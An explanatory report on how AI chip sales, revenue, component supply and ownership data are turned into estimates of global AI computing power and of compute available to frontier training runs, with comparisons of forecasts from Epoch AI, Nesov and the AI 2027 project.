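Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents excludes Bernstein's estimate. The interval is probably too narrow, since it doesn't cover the disagreement among the analysts Epoch AI draws on. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower figure of 200,000 chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

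AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and server processors together, so the estimate relies mainly on its statement that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Cambricon publishes the number of chips it sells. Excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI counts about 110,000 AI chips for 2025, equal in computing power to 29,000 H100s. The database leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

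### Checking the counts against the supply of parts

Every AI chip needs memory, advanced packaging and silicon wafers, so the supply of these parts limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI uses this limit as a check in a second data set, on chip components. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that data set starts from the chip counts for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It dates each quarter's chips eight to ten weeks earlier, because factories use the parts before the designer sells the chip. It also adds chips that the companies made but didn't sell, including about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025.

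Multiplying these counts by the parts in each chip, with an allowance for failures during production, gives the total demand. The supply figures for wafers come from TSMC's revenue, those for packaging capacity from industry reports, and those for HBM from memory makers' sales.

| Part | Share of 2025 supply that the four designers used | Rise in chip production that would use up the supply |
|---|---|---|
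| HBM | 90% | 11% |
| Advanced packaging | 87% | 15% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 900% |

The counts pass the test, because total demand stays below supply. Epoch AI puts the chance that demand exceeds supply over the year at about 5% for HBM and close to zero for packaging. Results for single quarters are less certain, because they depend on when each part entered production. Wafer supply provides almost no check on the counts, because AI chips use so few wafers.

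However, the test is only partly independent, because the demand side uses the same chip counts. It can show that a count is impossibly high but not that it is too low, since a shortfall would look like unused supply or purchases by other companies. It also can't detect errors as large as those that have occurred. If Nvidia's figure of 3 million Blackwell chips is right, the extra 460,000 needed $1.3–2.0 billion of HBM at $15 per gigabyte. That would raise the share of the 2025 supply to about 94–96%, which is still possible. The 1.1 million Trainium2s that never existed would have needed about $1.6 billion of HBM, or 3% of the supply for 2024 and 2025.

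Comparisons with outside estimates are more informative. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For Google's TPUs in 2025, Epoch AI's figure of 81,000 wafers is close to one research firm's 80,000, while JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 covers all of Broadcom's chips. These analysts may rely on some of the same industry reports.

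Epoch AI's method for estimating production costs, which it also uses for TPUs, can be checked against Nvidia's H20 chip. After the export ban, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Companies value inventory at production cost, so dividing the write-off by Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per chip gives the number of chips, about 600,000–700,000. Independent reports gave the same range, which supports the method.

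### The world total and its growth

On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power. The latest published total is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them during that year.

The difference between 15 and 20 million comes partly from later sales, because Nvidia's latest accounts in January ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI also raised its TPU estimate and lowered its Trainium2 estimate between the two figures. A growth rate should therefore come from a single version of the database, with all quarters calculated in the same way.

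Epoch AI has published two such growth rates. The older one, for the total stock of chips, is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. It is probably too high, because the database leaves out older chips and so makes the early totals too small. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, around the end of that year for Google and in 2024 for the others.

The newer rate refers to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that this quarterly total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

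These figures give a rough idea of the current total. If companies sold 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter, they sold about 16 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to around 36 million at the end of September.

The total is also based on 8-bit speeds, so it doesn't count the fast 4-bit units in Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's price-performance estimate does count them.

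Epoch AI doesn't subtract broken or retired chips, but this has made little difference so far. The database's chips from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. The delay between delivery and use matters more, because so many of the chips are new. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) assumes that installation takes one quarter, which would mean that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

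## Why doesn't revenue show how much computing power goes into training?

Chip revenue gives a fair idea of how much computing power chip makers have sold, but only a small and uncertain share of that computing power goes into any one training run. Some chips sit unused until there is electricity or a building for them, and many belong to companies that don't develop leading AI models. Those that do also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

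### From delivery to operation

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to a customer. That customer is often a server maker, which still has to assemble the machines and ship them to the company that will run them. Installing the machines in a data centre can then take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's methodology for estimating who owns AI chips.

CoreWeave offers the best evidence on the delay between buying GPUs and earning money from them because it regularly publishes the power capacity of its data centres. In early 2025, the delay was about three months. By the end of the year, CoreWeave had installed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI therefore assumes the delay shrank from one quarter to about five weeks, partly because storing chips worth $30,000–40,000 each ties up billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that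 CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 781,000 in operation.

The length of the delay greatly affects the world total. If installation took two quarters instead of one, about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 rather than 16 million, You estimates. The difference of 4 million is more than twice the computing power OpenAI used at the time.

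### How long chips stay in use

Chips also fail or become too inefficient to keep. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs during 2023, many of them low-powered models. It assumes no retirements in 2026, because demand for older chips is strong.

In company accounts, a machine's lifetime is the number of years its owner expects to use it. Depreciation spreads the machine's price over those years, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit in the early years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumed server life to five and a half.

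That November, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers were still heavily using its A100s from 2020. H100 rents rose during 2026, which also suggests that four-year-old chips can keep their value, at least during a shortage.

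The dispute matters much more for profits than for the amount of computing power, since a chip can keep working after its owner has written it off. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last three years account for 94% of all chips sold in the last six. Cutting every chip's life from six years to three would therefore remove only 6% of the chips in use. If sales stopped growing, the same change would eventually halve the number in use.

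### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership estimates start with Nvidia's statements about its customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud companies" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and counts Meta separately. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among the companies.

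| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' figures mostly cover 2024, so Epoch AI adjusted them for 2025 with data on capital spending. For example, if Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have taken a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

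A company's share of revenue also differs slightly from its share of chips, because the largest customers pay 5–10% less per server. If customers with a discount d provide a share h of the market, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

The method does not identify who owns about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. Smaller cloud companies, including those behind national AI projects, may own most of it. The estimate for Oracle is especially weak because only one research firm had published a figure for its purchases in 2024. Press reports can also mislead. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s, but Epoch AI calculates that this many chips would cost only about $20 billion, even in complete racks. The $40 billion may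 include other equipment or a later expansion.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, that contributes meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by renting hardware from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership.

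| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

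The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were running, and 51% if 12 million were.

OpenAI's figure comes from the power capacity it disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the main result. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

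The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta use AI chips for many purposes. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's own models. At Meta, the systems that choose posts and advertisements used about half of the capacity, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

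It's also unclear which chips to count when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts the computing as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the computing behind Microsoft's versions of its products and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. This choice can change a developer's total by 10–25%. It matters for training because OpenAI probably can't move Microsoft's chips from serving customers to research.

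### Training, experiments and serving

AI developers use their chips mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas, often on small models. A final training run produces a model for release, and inference serves finished models to customers. Published figures often combine experiments and final runs as "R&D" or "training".

OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI's summary of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up about 60% of the combined spending.

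Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other developers. If R&D takes half of a developer's computing capacity and final runs take less than half of that, final runs use less than a quarter of the total. The largest run uses even less if the developer trains several models.

Anthropic's stock-market filings give more reliable totals for 2026, but they combine training and serving. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

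Anthropic's computing power probably grew less than this spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company bought computing under short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the whole $10 billion went to rent, it would cover about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the quarter at $2.00 each per hour, or 1.3 million at $3.50.

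Future commitments are an even poorer guide to current capacity. Anthropic has about $895 billion of them, according to the amended filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. But some of the agreements don't start until sometime between 2028 and 2031, and others last up to twenty years.

### Many chips at one site

A large training run splits one model's work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at almost every step. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. So a developer can't train a model as easily on a million chips spread across ten distant data centres as on a million chips in one place. Google has trained a model across several data centres, but this requires fast connections between them and careful planning.

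Even the largest sites hold only part of a developer's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These have the computing power of 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s installed by September 2025 and 510,000 by March 2026.

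### From one quarter's sales to one training run

The table starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, and each row applies its range to the result of the row before. The price range is based on Epoch AI's estimates for Blackwell chips. The shares are rough assumptions that fit the evidence above, and the last two are the least certain.

| Step | Assumed range | Low result | High result |
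|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from processors and servers | 75–85% | $80.7 billion | $91.5 billion |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $14,000–19,000 | 4.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Running within six months | 85–100% | 3.6 million | 6.5 million |
| Used by the largest developer | 10–20% | 361,000 | 1.3 million |
| Used for R&D | 40–60% | 144,000 | 784,000 |
| Assigned to the largest run | 10–40% | 14,000 | 314,000 |
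| Linked closely enough to work together | 50–100% | 7,000 | 314,000 |

The quarter's sales would contribute between 7,000 and 314,000 H100-equivalents to the largest run, a 43-fold range. A real run would also use chips from earlier quarters.

The extremes are unlikely, because every assumption would have to be at its lowest or highest value at once. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the combined interval runs from about 20,000 to 116,000, a 6.0-fold range. Knowing exactly how many chips Nvidia sold would narrow it only to 5.8-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share assigned to the largest training run, which does not appear in any chip maker's accounts.

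The amount of computation also depends on how long the run lasts and what fraction of the chips' peak speed it achieves. If the run lasts two to six months at 15–30% of peak 8-bit speed, the full range extends from about 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a 260-fold difference.

### What the accounts leave unclear

Nvidia's quarterly revenue can differ from its production because it holds inventory. At the end of 2025, that inventory was worth $21 billion at cost. If all of it had been finished products with a 75% margin, it would have sold for $84 billion. The actual sales value is lower because inventory also includes parts and unfinished products.

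Nvidia also helps some customers buy its chips. Epoch AI notes that it invests directly in smaller cloud companies, which keeps a few large buyers from dominating the market. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to pay for data-centre capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032. These deals make revenue weaker evidence that customers have work for the chips, though they don't make the chip counts wrong, because the chips exist whoever finances them. Forlini reports that Broadcom, another supplier, could provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion in financing.

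Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026. They indicate roughly how much it expects to produce, but not when, and they don't represent chips that anyone can use today. Its cost of revenue in the latest quarter was about $29 billion, so at that pace the commitments would cover more than three years of costs.

Sales by country are a poor guide to where the chips are. Customers based in Taiwan provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but many of them build servers for others. Nvidia attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers to final buyers in the United States and Europe.

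China is harder to measure because some chips arrive there illegally. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia from 2022 to 2025. Smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's revenue includes the smuggled chips, but as sales to buyers outside China. Some Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, which adds to the computing power they can use but not to what they own.

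The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the subject of the inquiry isn't publicly known. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cites a *New York Times* report of 21 November 2026 that the inquiry is at an early stage. It may end without charges. The *Wall Street Journal*, which reported the investigation earlier, could not establish its precise focus. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, cites Reuters and says it is unclear which issues the regulator is examining.

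In 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by the country of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, which removed Singapore from the list. It is unclear whether the investigation concerns this change. The change doesn't affect how many chips Nvidia sold, and the news reports give no basis for revising the chip counts.

### Why a gross margin doesn't measure computing power

A gross margin contains even less information about quantity than revenue does. If a company sells N chips at price P and each costs C to produce, its gross margin is

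(N × P − N × C) ÷ (N × P) = 1 − C ÷ P

The number of chips sold cancels out of gross margin. Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% both in the quarter ending January 2026, when its revenue was $68.1 billion, and in the quarter ending July 2026, when its revenue was $96.2 billion.

To calculate the number of chips, an analyst needs total revenue and the production cost per chip as well as the margin, as in the calculation for Google's TPUs. At a margin of 75% and a production cost of $6,400 per chip, revenue of $1 billion corresponds to about 39,000 chips, and revenue of $100 billion to about 3.9 million.

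## How do forecasters turn these figures into compute forecasts?

Forecasters can calculate future computing power by multiplying spending by the computation a dollar buys, or by multiplying the number of chips that factories make by the speed of each chip. Both methods describe the same hardware, so they should give the same answer, and forecasters can use each to check the other.

### Two routes to the same number

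For a single training run, the money route is

training computation (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × computation per dollar (FLOP per $)

A reader of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* proposed the physical route in a reply to the post:

training computation (FLOP) = chip area produced (mm²) × speed per area (FLOP/s per mm²) × share of chips used in the run × running time (s)

To forecast the computing power sold worldwide in a year, a forecaster uses only the first two factors of the physical route.

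The two routes agree because the price of a chip cancels out. Spending is the number of chips times the price per chip, and speed per dollar is the speed of a chip divided by its price. Multiplying the two gives the number of chips times the speed per chip. Multiplying total chip area by speed per area gives the same result.

A chip maker's margin is part of the price, so it affects both terms of the money route but neither term of the physical route. Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips that cost $6,400 each to make. At an 80% margin they sell for $32,000 each, or $32 billion in total. If the margin falls to 60%, the price falls to $16,000, so a dollar buys twice as much computing, but the million chips bring in $16 billion.

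A forecaster who raised computation per dollar and kept spending at $32 billion would predict two million chips. Those chips would need twice as much memory and packaging, which suppliers could not have delivered in 2026. A falling margin therefore adds computing power only if factories can make the extra chips that buyers' savings would pay for.

### What the growth since 2024 consists of

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending in constant dollars must grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68 a year. In current dollars, price-performance grew 1.45-fold a year, so spending must grow 1.72-fold.

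The quarterly spending in Epoch AI's price-performance data adds up to $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, a 1.63-fold rise. This is a weak check, because all three rates are based on the same chip counts and prices. The market research firm Omdia separately estimated $123 billion for 2024 and expected $207 billion for 2025, a 1.68-fold rise.

Nvidia's accounts can be used to check the expected growth of 1.72-fold a year. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, revenue from processors and servers was $43.0 billion in the quarter ending October 2025, up 56% from a year earlier, so it was $27.6 billion in the quarter ending October 2024. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter ending July 2026. If 75–85% of that came from processors and servers, revenue from them grew between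 1.66-fold and 1.78-fold a year over the 21 months, a range that includes the expected 1.72.

The average hides a change in what drove the growth. In the year to July 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117%. If computing power sold still grew 2.5-fold, a dollar bought only about 1.15 times as much as the year before (2.5 / 2.17). There are several likely reasons:

- Most buyers had already switched to Blackwell by mid-2025, and the figures include no Rubin sales yet.
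- Epoch AI's 8-bit measure leaves out the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.
- Networking revenue had been growing faster than the rest, by 162% in the year to October 2025, so total data-centre revenue probably overstates the growth in spending on chips.

The 2.5-fold rate is also an average over more than two years and includes other companies' chips, so it may not match the rate for Nvidia's most recent year.

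Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If a dollar buys 1.45 times as much computing power as the year before, which is the usual improvement in current dollars, Nvidia would sell about 2.5 times as much computing power. If a dollar buys only 1.15 times as much, Nvidia would sell twice as much. Some of the extra revenue may come from Nvidia raising prices to cover more expensive memory, which would not increase the number of chips sold.

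Short-term extrapolations need similar care. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the January quarter includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so revenue per week would rise by only 4%.

### Why training computation has grown faster

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. That is twice the growth rate of computing power sold, so the largest runs must use a larger share of it each year. Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better chips.

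Part of the difference comes from leading developers' larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computing has grown about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, compared with roughly 1.7-fold for AI chips as a whole. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Developers have also put more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If the largest training runs gained computing power at the same rate, a factor of about 1.5 (5 / 3.3) of the fivefold annual growth in training compute would remain to be explained. Longer runs, training across several sites and using a higher share of the chips' peak speed could all contribute to that remainder.

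But these rates cover different periods. Sales of computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023, faster than training computation. There is also little public data on closed models since early 2025, so it isn't certain that training computation is still growing 5-fold.

A share can't keep rising for long. In You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow 4-fold a year while the total grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total.

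### Nesov's slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* applies the money route to the largest training systems. Nesov measured their speed in a 16-bit format and counted the full cost of each system, not just its chips.

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
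| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection at the same pace | – | $770 billion |

The speed of AI training systems grew about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost grew 2.35-fold a year between the last two existing systems, and better price-performance accounted for the rest. Nesov considers a $140 billion system barely plausible and a $770 billion system out of reach, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, growth in speed falls to the 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance. Training systems would become 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

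The reader who proposed the physical route predicted a milder slowdown. For the next few years, the reader assumes that speed per area grows 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold and the share of chips used in the largest run 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's rate. Later, the share stops growing, production grows 1.3-fold a year and speed per area 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold a year.

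Spending growth explained most of the gap between 1.4 and 1.56. Nesov compared the largest investment projects of the dot-com boom, about $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that the largest cloud companies could afford 25 years later. If spending grew at a similar rate after 2028, it would rise almost 1.1-fold a year. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, computing power would grow about 1.54-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain would arrive around 2045. The two participants then agreed that both methods gave roughly the same answer.

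The first part of Nesov's forecast has held up so far. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in Nesov's measure, somewhat more than the projected system in Abilene. The 2028 projection looks harder to meet, because it requires the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so a developer would need to link about four sites of that size to meet the projection.

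### What slower growth would do to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also forecast compute from spending. They took OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing budget up to 2030 and assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

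They translated this into "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, by the time a human needs, that it completes with a given success rate. Their forecast uses the formula

future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

In one model, if computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

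The proportional relationship depends on the assumption that better algorithms come only from experiments that need more computing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the possibility of AI systems speeding up software research enough to offset slower hardware growth. They found some support for one part of the forecasting model in two families of open-weight AI models, where time horizons rose steadily with training computation, but they don't consider this evidence decisive.

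### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the computing figures for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. It forecasts from physical quantities, using the same three rates as the reply to Nesov. Chip speed per unit of area grows 1.35-fold a year and chip production grows 1.65-fold, so total computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of that total grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing power grows 3.4-fold.

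Dean based the production rate on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, expecting capacity for both to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The 2026 estimate assumes that sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold from about 13 million in 2025.

| Year | Forecast production | Forecast total at end of year | Total sold by end of year, from Epoch AI's data |
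|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | About 53 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | – |

The forecast for 2025 was accurate to within about 10%, although only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running by then. The estimate for the leading company was also close. Dean put OpenAI at 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and 3.4-fold growth would give 1.56 million a year later, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.7 million.

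Spending seems to have exceeded the forecast by more than computing power did. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while You wrote in May that investment in AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. That would be two thirds more than Dean's figure, whereas sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would be a third more than Dean's 25 million. The two spending figures aren't exactly comparable, because some of the money pays for buildings and chips that will come into use later.

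The money-based calculation also shows a gap between Dean's own inputs. Dean put the full cost of one H100-equivalent at $25,000 in 2025, so the 11 million produced that year would cost $275 billion, but the forecast figure is $400 billion. For 2027, the same calculation gives $900 billion, much closer to the forecast $1 trillion.

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its longer-term forecast. In 2025 it estimated that AI data centres would use 435 gigawatts by 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI. An earlier version of the *Compute Forecast* gives the project's newer figure as 300 gigawatts, 31% less. Europe 2031 extends the newer forecast to about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. In its forecast, annual growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

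These rates are for electric power, which grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computation per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, if electric power grew 1.25-fold a year, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI has published two main projections for the largest training run of 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined physical limits and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. *What will AI look like in 2030?* extended current trends and projected training clusters that cost more than $100 billion and could support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP.

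Nesov's figures give a similar result. A Blackwell system costs about $22,000 for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year from 2026, the cost falls to about $5,700 by 2030, and $100 billion buys 1.75 × 10²² FLOP/s. That much hardware would complete about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months at 40% of peak.

However, the projection of 10²⁹ FLOP already includes a large slowdown from the headline rate of 5-fold a year for training computation. That total is about 5,000 times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4, which implies growth of roughly 3-fold a year from 2022 to 2030. At 5-fold a year, the largest run in 2030 would reach almost 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 80 times as much.

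*Trends in AI Supercomputers* similarly projects that the largest single system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. The projection is based on hardware costs having grown 1.9-fold a year. The power figure is near the middle of the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs to need that year.

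### How much the price-performance rate matters

The table shows how much computing power companies buy each year, with 2026 set to 1. It uses three annual growth factors for price-performance, which cover the range of published estimates. The lowest is typical of long-run FP32 trends, 1.5 is close to Epoch AI's latest estimate, and 2.1 matches ARK's forecast of a 53% yearly fall in cost. In the last two columns, spending grows 1.7-fold a year until 2030 and then stays constant.

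| Annual growth in price-performance | 2030, constant spending | 2035, constant spending | 2030, rising spending | 2035, spending rises until 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.9 | 11 | 24 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 38 | 42 | 321 |
| 2.1 | 19 | 794 | 162 | 6,634 |

The highest forecast is 7 times the lowest in 2030 and 75 times the lowest in 2035. Most of that range comes from the 2.1 rate, which is far above the measured trends. Forecasts using rates of 1.3 and 1.5 differ by a factor of 1.8 in 2030 and 3.6 in 2035.

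Spending determines how much the price-performance rate affects a forecast of when computing power will reach some threshold. With constant spending, buying 100 times as much computing power as in 2026 takes about 18 years if price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, 11 years at 1.5-fold and 6 years at 2.1-fold. If spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, it takes between 3.6 and 5.8 years across the same range of rates. The rate is therefore a major input only for forecasts that reach their threshold after the current spending boom.

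Spending can't grow 1.7-fold a year through 2035, though, because it would rise almost 120-fold in nine years. AI investment in 2026 is almost 1% of the world's economic output by You's estimate, so that rise would take it above everything the world now produces.

### How older forecasts turned out

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report estimating when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. The report compared the computation needed for training with estimates based on the human brain and other biological quantities, and its median estimate was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

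Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 32% more computation each year. This was slightly too cautious. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the MIT group found a long-run rate of 41% a year in 16-bit formats, and Epoch AI's rate for 2023–2025 is 49%. Over five years, computation per dollar would grow 4-fold at Cotra's rate, 5.6-fold at the MIT group's and 7.3-fold at Epoch AI's. In FP32, however, the MIT group found 31% a year, almost exactly Cotra's assumption.

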